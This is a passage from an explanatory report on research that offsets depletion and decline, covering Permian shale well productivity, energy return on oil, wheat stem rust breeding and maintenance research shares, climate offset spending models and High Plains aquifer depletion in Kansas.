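Other figures suggest that further gains will be harder. Analysts at the data company Enverus found that average output per oil well had roughly doubled in a decade but that the improvement had slowed, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology article *Shale wells producing more early on then declining faster than ever*. They also found that wells drilled since 2010 have declined more steeply after their initial peak. They attributed this partly to companies drilling wells closer together, because neighbouring wells compete for the same oil. Newer wells in older areas also produce more gas and less oil, since the pressure in the rock has already fallen.

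Estimates of how long the good sites will last differ. Rystad Energy's *Permian has enough premium inventory to sustain about 16 years of activity* (2026) counts sites that would be profitable at an oil price below $55 a barrel. Enverus' *Permian Basin the intervals keep coming* counts roughly 55,000 sites that would be profitable below $50. At 6,000 wells a year, these would last about nine years. The different prices explain some of the gap, and the firms' assumptions about the length and spacing of future wells may also contribute.

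Both figures can grow, as copper reserves do. Enverus found that drilling costs per foot had fallen by about 5 percent in a year, which made more sites profitable, and that companies had shown that more layers of rock were worth drilling. Deeper layers are also why BOE Report's columnist expected Permian output to hold for years instead of collapsing. Chevron and Occidental plan to inject fluids into old shale wells on a large scale to recover more oil, according to Journal of Petroleum Technology's *As Permian shifts from expansion to endurance*. Such methods played only a minor role in shale while there was plenty of good undrilled land. In this report's terms, Permian research is moving from widening the frontier to maintenance.

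### The energy it takes to get energy

Some researchers measure the difficulty of producing oil in energy instead of money. The energy return is the energy in the oil a field delivers, divided by the energy companies use to find, drill for and lift it. The ecologist Charles Hall did much to popularise the idea. The Danish Board of Technology's *Oil-based Technology and Economy* (2004) covered the energy needed to produce oil and scenarios for depletion.

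The argument is that companies use the easiest oil first, so the return falls over time and less energy is left for everyone else. The fraction left over is:

net share = 1 − (1 ÷ energy return)

At an energy return of 50, companies use 2 percent of the energy they produce and the rest of the economy gets 98 percent. The economy's share falls to 95 percent at a return of 20, 90 percent at 10, 80 percent at 5 and 50 percent at 2, so the loss is small at first and then grows very quickly. At a return of 1, a field would use as much energy as it supplied, and no rise in the oil price could make it a net source of energy. On this view, people who watch only costs and prices may notice the problem too late.

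When the energy return falls from 20 to 10, each barrel takes twice as much energy to produce, but companies need to produce only about 6 percent more oil to deliver the same net energy. That increase is less than the output lost to one year of natural decline, and it would be spread over decades. The return becomes a serious constraint only once it falls to around 5 or below.

A low energy return can also make economic sense, because some kinds of energy are worth more than others. A company may use natural gas to produce oil that sells for several times as much per unit of energy. A plant that makes gasoline from coal delivers less energy than it takes in, but cars can't run on coal. The energy return matters more for a society that depends on oil to produce its oil than for one with plenty of gas, nuclear or solar power.

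The energy return on oil doesn't have to fall. Canadian oil sands companies, which often heat the ground with steam to extract the oil, have cut both their costs and the energy they use, according to the IEA. Shale costs fell from over $90 to about $50 a barrel, which would be hard to explain if oil were taking rapidly more energy to produce, since those costs include the energy that companies pay for. This evidence isn't conclusive, because cheaper energy and drilling services account for some of the fall. The physical limit is real, but the energy return is a poor guide to how much research oil needs, since it leaves out labour, equipment and everything else that companies could save.

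### AI in drilling and reservoir work

Oil companies have used computers to interpret underground data for more than 60 years. Cuddington and Moss list about 30 computer technologies that came into widespread use between 1961 and 1990. The first was software to interpret measurements of gravity, which varies slightly with the density of the rock below. Digital processing of seismic data followed in 1965, computer simulation of oil flow in reservoirs in 1971, and three-dimensional seismic surveys in 1981. These are some of the techniques behind the large effect Cuddington and Moss estimated for gas.

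Companies now describe many uses for AI, but measured results are scarce. The IEA's study of decline rates has one sentence on the subject, about companies looking for ways to use AI to map reservoirs, adjust drilling and production, and predict equipment maintenance. Permian producers are using it to adjust the operation of whole fields, according to the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*. ConocoPhillips told S&P Global that it had become about 15 percent more efficient in 2024 and 2025, measured by feet drilled and well sections fractured per day. It says software that adjusts fracturing in real time is one of the technologies raising productivity. But the company was also drilling longer wells over those two years, and it does not say how much of the gain came from software.

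To measure the effect of AI, a company would need to compare wells planned with AI to wells planned without it that have the same length and are in the same rock. Shale suits this comparison because companies drill thousands of similar wells a year, and each produces most of its oil within two years. Copper explorers may make only one significant discovery in five years, which is too few for such a comparison. The shale comparison would still have to allow for the quality of each location, or it would repeat the mistake that Montgomery and O'Sullivan found in earlier estimates.

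If AI made replacement wells and equipment 10 percent cheaper, the $500 billion annual bill would fall by $50 billion. If it slowed the natural decline of the world's fields from 8 to 7 percent a year, and spending fell in proportion, the saving would be about $60 billion a year. Either saving is roughly ten times the combined research budgets of PetroChina, Sinopec and Saudi Aramco. But neither improvement would change the replacement share much. With demand growing by 1 percent a year, slowing the decline to 7 percent would lower the share only from 89 to 88 percent.

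Oil recovery also has more room to improve than copper processing. A copper plant that captures 90 percent of the metal can gain at most 11 percent more from the same ore. Pumping and water injection may leave around two thirds of the oil in the rock, and raising recovery from a third to a half would give 50 percent more oil from the same fields. Better models of where the remaining oil lies could help engineers decide where to drill and what to inject, but the main obstacle would still be the cost of the extra wells, carbon dioxide, steam and chemicals. Methods that go beyond pumping and water injection supply only about 3 percent of the world's oil, although some have been in use for decades.

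Any gains from AI would appear sooner in shale than in new conventional fields. New conventional projects take almost 20 years on average from an exploration licence to the first oil, including about five years to find the field, eight to assess and approve it, and six to build the wells, platforms and pipelines. AI could shorten the first two stages, although companies would still need test wells and permits, and it would do less to speed up construction. A shale company can go from approval to production in as little as three months. If AI can design a better well, the company could confirm the improvement within a year or two, and it and its competitors could then use the design in the several thousand wells they have to drill anyway.

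## Keeping crop yields from falling in the United States

American farming is the one sector where economists have measured the share of research that goes to replacing lost output, which they did by asking the scientists. Oil companies can estimate what they spend on replacing lost output, but nobody has measured how much of their research serves that purpose.

### Seventy years of flat wheat yields

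US wheat yields rose 3.5-fold between 1866 and 2007, and maize yields sixfold, according to Piesse and Thirtle (2010), in *Agricultural R&D, technology and productivity*. Nearly all of the wheat increase came after 1940. For the 70 years before that, wheat yields were typically around 12 to 15 bushels an acre, while machines greatly reduced the hours of work. Economic historians long took the flat yields as a sign that breeding had contributed little.

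Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode argued the opposite in *The Red Queen and the Hard Reds* (2002). They found that American farmers had changed the varieties they grew and how they grew them. On the Great Plains, for example, farmers took up Turkey wheat, which Mennonite settlers brought to Kansas from the Russian Empire in the 1870s, and later Marquis, from Canada. Insects, diseases and weeds were getting worse over the same period. Olmstead and Rhode concluded that without the changes, yields would have fallen sharply everywhere, and large parts of the wheat belt could not have supported commercial farming. They credited biological innovation with about half of the growth in labour productivity in wheat between 1839 and 1909.

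Some of this effort expanded the area where wheat could be grown rather than maintaining yields. Turkey wheat let farmers plant dry, cold land that earlier varieties could not tolerate, which lowered the national average because that land yields less. The flat average therefore understates what the new varieties achieved, and it can't show how much of the achievement was maintenance.

### How a fungus gets past a resistance gene

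Stem rust is a fungus that grows inside wheat plants, feeds on their sugars and forms rust-coloured blisters full of spores. A bad attack can destroy a healthy-looking crop in the last few weeks before harvest. Fungicides work against it, but protection has mostly come from resistance genes bred into the wheat.

A typical resistance gene gives the plant a receptor, a protein that recognises one particular protein from the fungus. When the receptor detects it, the plant cells around the infection kill themselves and the fungus starves. If a mutation changes the fungal protein enough, the receptor no longer recognises it. An infected field releases so many spores that such a mutant is likely to appear eventually. The mutant has no advantage on wheat that lacks the gene, but where farmers have planted the same resistant variety across a whole region, it may be the only strain that can feed.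 The wind then carries its spores from field to field.

In the early 1950s, a strain of stem rust called race 15B overcame the resistance of the wheat varieties that farmers were growing in the northern plains. It destroyed most of the durum wheat, the kind used for pasta, in 1953 and 1954.

Breeders around the world later relied heavily on Sr31, a gene they had transferred into wheat from rye. It protected wheat from stem rust for more than two decades, until scientists in Uganda found the disease on wheat that carried the gene in 1998. The new strain, Ug99, spread through East Africa and reached Yemen and Iran, and by 2006 a variant had also overcome Sr24, another widely used gene. Investment in breeding for stem rust resistance had declined, according to CIMMYT, the international maize and wheat breeding centre in Mexico, and most popular varieties were susceptible. Many Ethiopian farmers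 grew Digalu, a variety that resisted Ug99, but a different strain of stem rust devastated it in 2013.

To replace a failed gene, breeders look for a new one, often in a wild relative of wheat or a very old variety. They cross it into a modern wheat, then cross the offspring back to the modern parent for several generations to remove the unwanted genes that came with the new one. They grow the resulting plants in fields full of rust and compare yields at many sites over several years. This takes about ten years. If it goes well, farmers harvest as much as they did before the old gene failed, so the work never appears as a rise in yields.

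A team led by the economist Philip Pardey at the University of Minnesota estimated the value of this work, using long records of rust losses to work out how often bad years come and climate models to map where the fungus can live. Without the research and disease control of 1961 to 2009, the world would have lost 6.2 million tonnes of wheat a year, worth $1.12 billion at 2010 prices, according to Down To Earth's *Dust off the rust*. The team calculated that these expected losses would justify spending up to $51 million a year on new resistant varieties. That is less than 5 percent of the losses avoided, and about ten times the yearly cost of the $26 million, five-year programme that the Gates Foundation was funding. Because the $51 million is based on expected losses, an adequate programme might cost less.

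For leaf rust, a related disease, *A probabilistic bio-economic assessment* estimates that losses would average 8.6 million tonnes a year from 2000 to 2050, and that spending $50.5 million a year on research would be justified. That sum is about 0.1 percent of the $50.4 billion that governments worldwide spent on farm research in 2023, according to UN data cited by Cozier (2026) in *Agriculture R&D*. For maintenance to make up 40 percent of farm research, the spending would have to be spread over a great many pests, crops and places.

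Pardey argues that money cannot solve stem rust permanently because, as CIMMYT quotes him, "the actual solution sows the seeds of its own destruction". But some solutions last much longer than others. Sr2, a gene that breeders moved into bread wheat in the 1920s, still gives partial protection, possibly because it slows the fungus instead of stopping it. American crews also spent decades digging up barberry bushes, where stem rust reproduces sexually and shuffles its genes, and fewer new strains appeared as a result. Maintenance work can therefore reduce how much maintenance is needed later.

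### What scientists said their research was for

In 1986, Edward Adusei and George Norton conducted the first survey, which Adusei describes in his dissertation, *Evaluation of the importance and magnitude of agricultural maintenance research*. They asked scientists at the experiment stations, the public research centres attached to state universities, what percentage of their research effort went to maintenance. The answers averaged about 35 percent for research on particular crops and animals, and differed significantly between commodities.

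Adusei also looked for the deterioration in farm data by estimating how the output of grains, hay, livestock and poultry responded to past research. For some commodities the benefit rose and then declined, as expected if old results wear out. But most of the estimates were not statistically significant, so the data only weakly supported the scientists' answers.

A follow-up survey in 2008 found that maintenance made up a higher share of commodity research, roughly 41 percent. For research not tied to a particular crop or animal, the share was about 29 percent, according to *Is the Share of Agricultural Maintenance Research Rising?* Sparger and colleagues put the overall share at about 40 percent, which implies that commodity work made up around nine tenths of the total.

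The 2009 study then tested what drives spending on maintenance research, using seven variables in five groups: research funding, climate, land degradation, pest and pathogen control, and what farmers produce. Every group except land degradation had a statistically significant effect. Land degradation is the closest of the five to depletion, since it means that farmers have used up some of the soil's quality. Its measure may have been too crude to show an effect. But taken at face value, the one research share that anyone has measured mostly reflects adapting pests and changing conditions, which the opening section counted separately from depletion. (Irrigation water, which some farmers really are using up, is a different matter.)

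The maintenance share also falls when states provide less of the research funding, according to Sparger and colleagues, who suggest that money from outside the state may push scientists towards other work. Short grants are one plausible reason. Good Fruit Grower's *The land-grant mission* describes research programmes that increasingly depend on grants of three to five years, as state and federal base funding shrinks or is awarded by competition. In that article, Nyrop, of Cornell University's AgriTech station, points out that nobody can plant a new orchard for every grant. Such short grants also make it difficult to watch a pest adapt over 15 years.

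The surveys measure the maintenance research that scientists do, which can be less than farmers need. If a state cuts its budget and its scientists stop monitoring a disease, the measured share of maintenance research drops even though the disease keeps evolving.

The answers also depend on how scientists classify mixed work, such as crossing a high-yielding wheat with a rust-resistant one. They may call routine projects "maintenance" because the word sounds essential, or avoid it because it sounds dull. The 1986 survey covered only public scientists. Seed and chemical companies do a lot of the work of replacing products that insects and weeds have become resistant to, and the share of their research that goes to maintenance could be quite different.

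The latest survey is 18 years old. The only newer figure comes from Pardey, who said at an event in Washington that between 40 and 60 percent of US agricultural research only maintains current productivity. Agri-Pulse's *Economists ring alarm bells on ag R and D landscape* reports the remark but cites no study. Funding cuts could explain a share that high. US public spending on farm research has fallen by about a third in real terms since 2002. If maintenance took 40 percent of the original budget and its cost had not changed, it would now take 60 percent of what is left. This assumes that the cuts fell only on other research, which the finding about state funding makes doubtful.

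### A knowledge stock with a 30-year delay

Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues did not ask anyone about the purpose of research. Their model uses annual data on the total factor productivity of US farms from 1948 onwards. Their equations are roughly:

log(productivity) = constant + 0.503 × log(knowledge stock) + effect of weather

knowledge stock = *w*₀ × this year's spending + *w*₁ × last year's spending + ... + *w*₅₀ × spending 50 years ago

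The weights *w* add up to 1. They start near zero, peak at around year 30 and then decline. The researchers tried many curves of this shape and kept the one that best predicted productivity. Under that curve, a dollar of research delivers only about 0.1 percent of its total effect within 10 years, 8 percent within 20, 41 percent within 30 and 79 percent within 40.

The 0.503 is an elasticity, so a 1 percent larger knowledge stock raises productivity by about half a percent. The main version counts only public spending in the stock. When a company develops a better tractor or seed, it charges more for it, and the official statistics treat the improvement as a larger input rather than higher productivity. Adding private research to the stock gave a similar elasticity, 0.453.

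Piesse and Thirtle similarly put the delay between research spending and gains on farms at up to 25 to 40 years, because results from trial plots have to reach farmers, who then have to learn and adopt them.

The elasticity is less certain. Farm productivity and the knowledge stock both rose smoothly for most of the period, so they would match fairly well even if one didn't cause the other. Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues argue that theory gives good reason to expect a causal link. When they allowed for a steady upward trend from other causes, the elasticity dropped to 0.335. A more flexible way of removing the trend gave 0.474, and another dataset gave 0.607.

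Research done abroad or in other industries could also explain some of the growth. Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues think the effect of such research may be limited, because the flexible method barely changed their result. Piesse and Thirtle consider spillovers between research jurisdictions as important as the benefits at home, and note that estimated returns fell once studies accounted for these spillovers.

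The model estimates the effect of weather from year-to-year variation. Time spent above 25°C lowers farm productivity, and 3°C of warming would cut it by nearly 11 percent. Combining these estimates with climate models gives an average productivity loss by 2050, relative to the weather of the 1950s, of 7.8 percent in the lowest of four emissions scenarios and 13.1 percent in the highest. The 95 percent range for the lowest scenario runs from a loss of 15.3 percent to a tiny gain. The projection assumes that farms will stay as sensitive to heat as they have been. That might be too pessimistic, although the researchers cite evidence that US farming has become more sensitive.

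### What it would cost to offset the warming

To make up for these losses, the knowledge stock in 2050 would have to be 16.7 to 28.2 percent larger than without climate change. Because the weights add up to 1, the stock equals one year's spending if spending stays the same for 50 years. Keeping the stock 16.7 percent larger in the long run therefore requires a budget that is permanently 16.7 percent larger. The increase would be 14 percent of the larger budget (0.167 ÷ 1.167), or 22 percent in the highest scenario.

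With the lower elasticity of 0.335, the same calculation gives 21 to 32 percent. The choice of elasticity therefore affects the result about as much as the choice of emissions scenario.

These shares are much smaller than the 31 to 43 percent in the opening section, which came from a fixed increase of $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion a year starting in 2021. That increase is larger because it has to meet a 2050 deadline, by which time only 41 percent of its eventual yearly effect would have arrived. It therefore has to be about 2.4 times the long-run need, and most of it could stop after 2050.

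The best-known result, that spending must grow by 5.2 to 7.8 percent a year, is even more sensitive to the delay. Spending that grows at a constant rate is concentrated in the final years, and research done in the 2040s has almost no effect by 2050.

| | Lowest emissions scenario | Highest emissions scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity loss by 2050 | 7.8% | 13.1% |
| Extra knowledge stock needed in 2050 | 16.7% | 28.2% |
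| Long-run share of the enlarged budget | 14% | 22% |
| Fixed extra spending from 2021 | $2.2 billion a year | $3.8 billion a year |
| Total extra spending to 2050, fixed increase | $66 billion | $114 billion |
| Yearly growth in spending from 2021, if constant | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Total extra spending to 2050, constant growth | $208 billion | $434 billion |
| Budget in 2050, constant growth | about $23 billion | about $47 billion |

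The constant-growth path costs three to four times as much as the fixed increase for the same result in 2050. The researchers chose it because it is simple and easy to compare with past budgets. Ortiz-Bobea nevertheless prefers it as a policy, according to SIEPR's *Large-scale investment in research needed to maintain US agriculture*. It has some advantages, since a research system may not be able to absorb a sudden increase of 44 percent or more, and the late spending would bring benefits after 2050, when warming may be worse. But the growth rates are a poor measure of how much research would go to offsetting climate change, because they mostly reflect how late the effort would start.

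Delaying the increase sharply raises the spending required. An increase that begins in 2027 would reach only 19 percent of its eventual effect in the 24 years to 2050. The extra spending would then have to be a fixed $4.8 billion to $8.3 billion a year, compared with a total budget of about $5 billion in 2020.

Some of the projected damage should already have happened. The model projects a loss of 4.5 to 5.6 percent by 2025, so keeping productivity at its 2025 level would take a stock only 7 to 17 percent larger. Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues could not confirm this early damage in the weather record, where the effect of recent trends is still unclear.

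Past budget decisions may lower productivity about as much as the warming. The study's dollar figures imply that, at 2020 spending levels, the knowledge stock would shrink from about $6.2 billion in 2025 to $5.5 billion in 2050 even without climate change, because the larger budgets of earlier decades gradually lose their effect. At an elasticity of 0.503, that decline would lower productivity by about 6 percent.

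### Forty percent or all of it

In this model, all of a constant research budget goes to maintenance, while the share in the surveys is about 40 percent. The two figures are answers to different questions about what would happen without the research.

A breeder who raises wheat yields by 1 percent would correctly call this an improvement in a survey. In the model, that gain wears off within 50 years, so another breeder has to find another 1 percent just to keep yields level. The 50-year limit was set in advance, following the usual practice in the field, and the data determined only the shape of the curve within it. The data therefore did not establish that all research expires.

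Some knowledge expires, as with Sr31, but some lasts. Most modern wheat still carries genes for short stems that breeders introduced more than 60 years ago, and those genes keep heavily fertilised plants from falling over. Research can also remain useful after a better method replaces it, because the better method often builds on it.

The model also implies that if all public research stopped, the knowledge stock would reach zero after 51 years and, because the equation uses logarithms, so would productivity. That is implausible, since American farmers would presumably still know how to grow wheat. The equation is a reasonable guide for budgets within the range of past experience, but not for an end to public research.

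Productivity growth under a flat research budget could help decide between the 40 percent estimate and the model. If 40 percent of research is enough to hold productivity steady, the other 60 percent should keep raising it, whereas under the model growth should fade to zero. Growth in research spending slowed from 1970, and growth in farm productivity slowed a few decades later, which fits the model well. But the productivity slowdown has other possible explanations, including a shift of public research towards the environment and food safety, so this evidence is only suggestive.

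A rough middle estimate starts with the survey share, 40 percent of a $5 billion budget or $2 billion, and adds the long-run cost of offsetting warming. That cost would be $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion a year, bringing maintenance to between 49 and 54 percent of the enlarged budget. This probably counts some work twice, because scientists in 2008 were already dealing with a changing climate. Still, if the United States funded all of this work, a fair guess is that about half of public farm research would go directly to preventing a decline in yields.

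### What AI can speed up, and what waits for a harvest

Breeders summarise the speed of their work in a formula:

gain per year = (selection intensity × accuracy × genetic variation) ÷ years per breeding cycle

Selection intensity is how selective the breeder is, and accuracy is how well the breeder's ranking of the plants matches their true genetic value. Machine learning mainly affects accuracy and the length of the cycle. A breeder trains a model on plants with both DNA data and field results, then uses it to pick parents among seedlings that have never been in a field. Suppose field trials give an accuracy of 0.7 and take five years, while the model's predictions give 0.5 and take two. The gain per year would be almost 80 percent higher with the model. This advantage shrinks over time because each round of crossing shuffles the genes, so breeders must keep collecting new field data.

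Breeders can also grow new generations faster than they used to. In 2018 Watson and colleagues showed that spring wheat can produce up to six generations a year in greenhouses with 22 hours of light a day. The extra speed comes from lighting rather than AI, but it lets breeders act on predictions sooner.

AI may eventually change how breeders get new genes for disease resistance. In 2025 a team at the University of California, Davis, led by Gitta Coaker, used AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, to redesign a plant receptor so that it recognised bacteria it previously could not detect. Rust, a fungus, is a different problem from bacteria, and a receptor that works in the laboratory can still fail in a field. But designing the receptors breeders need would be much quicker than searching for them in wild grasses.

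Combining several resistance genes could reduce the work more than finding single genes faster. If one spore in a million can get past a given gene, only about one in a trillion can get past two. In 2021 Ming Luo and colleagues put five stem rust genes into wheat as a single block, so that breeders could pass them on together. These odds hold only if farmers don't also grow varieties with just one of the genes, which would let the fungus overcome them one at a time. Luo's wheat is genetically engineered, and American farmers grow almost no engineered wheat, so regulation and buyers' attitudes may limit its use more than the science does.

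Much of the remaining work still has to wait for growing seasons. Yields vary with the weather, so a breeder can't tell from a single year's trial whether a variety is good or was lucky. No model trained on past trials can reliably predict how a variety will do against a strain of rust that does not exist yet. Seed also takes time to multiply. A hectare of wheat yields enough seed to plant about 35 more, so a variety that starts on one hectare could cover about 43,000 hectares in its fourth season and 1.5 million, around a tenth of US wheat land, in its fifth. Breeders can save some time by growing seed in the opposite hemisphere during the northern winter.

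Pesticides face a similar limit. The cost of developing a new crop-protection product has risen to $307 million, according to Fertilizer Daily's *Crop protection R&D costs climb to $307M* (2026), and the largest increases came from regulators' demands for data, not from laboratory discovery. Companies have to show how a chemical affects people and wildlife and how much of it remains on the harvested crop. An AI system could propose thousands of promising molecules in a week, but companies would still have to grow the crop to measure the residues. If discovery made up 40 percent of the cost and AI halved that part, the total would fall by only 20 percent.

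Shortening the delay would be valuable even if AI did nothing else. If every stage from research to adoption took a third less time, the effect of spending would peak around year 20 instead of year 30. A spending increase starting in 2027 could then offset the damage from warming by 2050 for about $1.4 billion to $2.4 billion a year, instead of $4.8 billion to $8.3 billion. The long-run climate share would stay at 14 to 22 percent, because it depends on the size of the damage and the elasticity, not on the delay.

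Whether the 30 years can realistically be cut by a third depends on how that time is spent. Breeding a variety takes about 10 years, and trials and seed multiplication limit how much that can be shortened. The other 20 or so years go to the science that comes before the first cross and to adoption by farmers. AI systems could probably speed up the science a good deal, but farmers will still want to see a variety do well in their neighbours' fields for a season or two before they plant it.

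## Irrigating from the High Plains aquifer

American wheat breeders can usually replace a resistance gene that has failed, but farmers who irrigate from the High Plains aquifer can't replace the water they use up, at least not within a lifetime. The aquifer is a body of water-filled sand, gravel and porous rock under 111.8 million acres in eight states, from South Dakota to Texas. Many people call all of it the Ogallala, after its largest part. Irrigation takes about 95 percent of the water pumped from it.

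### How pumping mines an aquifer

Rain and river water seep into an aquifer, a process called recharge, and some water leaves naturally through springs and streams. When farmers pump more than recharge can replace, the water level falls and the part of the aquifer still full of water, called the saturated thickness, gets thinner.

The latest survey of the whole aquifer, USGS's *Water-Level and Recoverable Water in Storage Changes, High Plains Aquifer*, covers the period from about 1950, when large-scale irrigation began, to 2019. The water level fell by 16.5 feet on average. The aquifer lost 286 million acre-feet, or about 10 percent of the water that wells could recover. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot and is about 1,233 cubic metres.)

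The losses are very uneven. The level barely changed under 56 percent of the area, but it fell by an average of 44 feet in Texas, which accounts for 59 percent of the lost water. The total loss averages about 4.2 million acre-feet a year, compared with irrigation pumping of 19.4 million in 2000 and 13.0 million in 2015. Recharge and other flows have therefore replaced most of the pumped water across the aquifer as a whole. But David Steward and colleagues at Kansas State University estimated in 2013 that recharge in Kansas supplied only about 15 percent of what farmers pumped.

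The aquifer's water level in Kansas rose by 0.2 feet in 2025, after five years of decline, according to the Kansas Geological Survey's *Groundwater levels in the Kansas High Plains aquifer see first overall increase*. Heavy rain helped by reducing the need to irrigate. Over the past 30 years, the level has fallen by an average of 0.57 feet a year across the state and 1.66 feet (half a metre) a year in the southwest.

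A decline of half a metre a year is fast by world standards. Jasechko, Seybold and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid groundwater decline and some cases of recovery in aquifers globally*, analysed records from 170,000 wells in 1,693 aquifer systems. Water levels were falling by more than 0.1 metres a year in 36 percent of the aquifers and by more than 0.5 metres in 12 percent, according to Scimex's *Groundwater may be rapidly declining in aquifers globally*. The team could compare this century with the 1980s and 1990s for 542 aquifers. The decline had sped up in about 30 percent of them, slowed in 20 percent and reversed in 16 percent.

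### The cost of a falling water level

A rotating sprinkler on the High Plains typically waters a circle of about 125 acres. Suppose the saturated thickness under one such field is 60 metres and the water level then falls by 30 metres.

The farmer has to lift every cubic metre of water, which weighs 1,000 kilograms, 30 metres further:

extra energy = 1,000 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 30 m = 294,000 joules, or about 0.08 kilowatt-hours

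A pump that is 75 percent efficient uses about 0.11 kilowatt-hours to lift a cubic metre of water 30 metres, which costs about a cent at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A foot of water on each of the 125 acres comes to about 154,000 cubic metres, so the extra 30 metres of lift would add about $1,700 a year to the electricity bill, or $13 an acre. At southwest Kansas's average rate of decline, the water table would take 59 years to fall 30 metres, so the cost would rise by less than 25 cents an acre each year.

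The loss of flow is more serious. When a pump runs, the water level around the well dips, and water flows in from the sides through the saturated layer. A thinner layer gives the water less room to flow through and leaves the pump less depth to draw down. For an idealised well that reaches the bottom of the aquifer, the flow is:

flow = π × K × (H² − h²) ÷ ln(R ÷ r)

*K* measures how easily water moves through the ground, *H* is the saturated thickness, and *h* is the depth of water left in the well while the pump runs. *R* is the distance from the well at which pumping no longer affects the water level, and *r* is the radius of the well. If the pump always draws the water down to the same fraction of *H*, the flow is proportional to the square of *H*, so halving the saturated thickness cuts the flow to a quarter.

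Maize can use about a third of an inch of water a day in midsummer, and supplying that to 125 acres takes a well delivering about 800 gallons a minute. At 200 gallons a minute, the farmer can fully water only 31 acres. Losing irrigation on the other 94 acres costs more than the extra electricity if an irrigated acre earns at least $18 a year more than a dry one, as it usually should. *Groundwater Regulation and Land Market Outcomes in Irrigated Agriculture* (Lindamood and Sampson, 2026) reports that Kansas irrigates 15 percent of its cropland and gets over 30 percent of its crop value from it. This means the crop on an irrigated acre is worth about 2.4 times as much as the crop on a dry one, before costs. Farmers can reduce the loss by watering earlier in the season, so the soil stores some of the water, or by connecting several weak wells.

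About 6 percent of the aquifer's area had lost at least half of its saturated thickness by 2019, so the formula suggests that wells there can deliver at most a quarter of their original flow.

The cost of energy also does little to slow the pumping. Kansas farmers pay for the energy to lift water but not for the water itself. Hendricks and Peterson followed more than 14,000 Kansas fields for 16 years and estimated that a 10 percent rise in pumping cost reduces water use by about 1 percent.

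### Deeper wells, better sprinklers and hardier maize

The simplest response to a falling water level is to drill deeper. Debra Perrone and Scott Jasechko compiled records of 11.8 million American wells for a 2019 paper, *Deeper well drilling an unsustainable stopgap to groundwater depletion*. Typical new wells were getting deeper 1.4 to 9.2 times as often as they were getting shallower, depending on the area. A deeper well can reach water that a shallow one has lost, but it adds no water to the aquifer, and a well that already reaches the aquifer's base gains nothing from further drilling.

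Sprinklers have become much better at getting water to the crop. Older rotating systems spray it from high above the field, where some evaporates or blows away. Newer ones have nozzles that hang close to the plants. Suppose the share of water reaching the crop rose from 85 to 95 percent. A farmer growing the same maize on the same land could pump 11 percent less, or pump the same amount and grow a crop that needs 12 percent more water.

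Many farmers in western Kansas used the gain to grow more. To save water, state and federal programmes helped pay for the new nozzles. In *Does efficient irrigation technology lead to reduced groundwater extraction?*, Pfeiffer and Lin Lawell (2014) found that farmers pumped more groundwater after the conversion, partly because they changed which crops they grew. In *Paradox on the plains*, Lin (2013) called such programmes "a well-intentioned policy gone awry". The increase in pumping is a rebound effect, which the economist William Stanley Jevons described for coal in 1865. The new nozzles make each gallon pumped more valuable, and they work with weaker wells, so farmers can keep pumping in places where they would otherwise have stopped.

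Farmers chose whether to convert, and those already planning to grow crops that need more water may have been the most likely to do so, so cause and effect are harder to separate. A simulation by Ashwell and Peterson for northwest Kansas also suggested that subsidies for efficient equipment could increase pumping. But pumping from the whole aquifer was a third lower in 2015 than in 2000, although the irrigated area had changed little. Weather explains some of the drop, since 2015 was very wet in Texas, and wells that can no longer deliver as much water probably explain some of it too. The Kansas result therefore shows only that efficient sprinklers can speed up depletion.

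Seed companies have bred maize that copes better with drought. Gaffney and colleagues, mostly at the company that sells one such line, reported in 2015 that it yielded 6.5 percent more than other hybrids where water was short and 1.9 percent more where it was plentiful. The US Department of Agriculture found that farmers planted drought-tolerant maize on 22 percent of US maize land in 2016, and on about 40 percent in Kansas and Nebraska. A gain of 6.5 percent is useful in a dry year but small compared with the loss of three quarters of a well's flow.

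Where the water runs out, farmers return to rain-fed crops. *The Historically Evolving Impact of the Ogallala Aquifer* (2014), by Richard Hornbeck and Pinar Keskin, compares counties over the aquifer with similar counties nearby. Irrigation at first made farms less sensitive to drought, but farmers then switched to thirstier crops and became more sensitive again. Farmers in the nearby counties without groundwater had kept drought-resistant practices, which the irrigators would have to relearn. Hornbeck and Keskin estimated from land prices that the aquifer was worth $26 billion to farmers in 1974 and $9 billion in 2002. Jillian Deines and colleagues projected in 2020 that 24 percent of the land now irrigated from the aquifer will be unable to support irrigation by 2100, and that about an eighth of that land has soil too poor for rain-fed crops.

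There is no estimate of the share of farm research that goes to water scarcity. The Department of Agriculture funds projects specifically on the Ogallala, but the surveys of maintenance research don't include a separate figure for water.

### Pumping limits in Sheridan County

About 60 farmers in northwest Kansas agreed to cut their water use by about 20 percent starting in 2013, under a plan that needed little new research. In 2012 the state legislature had allowed local groundwater districts to propose their own pumping limits, which become law once the state's chief engineer approves them. The plan covered a 99-square-mile area known as Sheridan 6. Each farmer could use 55 inches of water per acre over five years and decide how much to use each year. Meters record the pumping, and the maximum penalty is $1,000 a day.

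*Adaptation to an irrigation water restriction imposed through local governance* (Drysdale and Hendricks, 2018) compared farms inside the boundary with farms two to five miles outside it, before and after the limits began. The limits reduced water use by 26 percent, mostly because farmers put less water on the same crops. *The Impacts of a Local Enhanced Management Area on Groundwater Use* (Lambert, Golden and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison between 169 wells inside the area and 199 within three miles of it. It found a 24 percent reduction in the first five years and 12 percent in the next five.

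The second figure is smaller partly because neighbouring farmers adopted a looser limit of their own in 2018, so the comparison group was also saving water. Total pumping inside Sheridan 6 stayed well below its earlier level, at 85,400 acre-feet in the first five years under the limits and 88,700 in the next five, compared with 126,200 in the five years before them.

The farmers were allowed 114,000 acre-feet in each period. Lambert and colleagues infer from the gap between allowance and use that the limit never constrained them. That may be true of the area as a whole, but it may not be true of every farm. A careful farmer with a five-year allowance will save some water in case the last summer is dry. Some wells may also have come close to their limits while others had plenty left.

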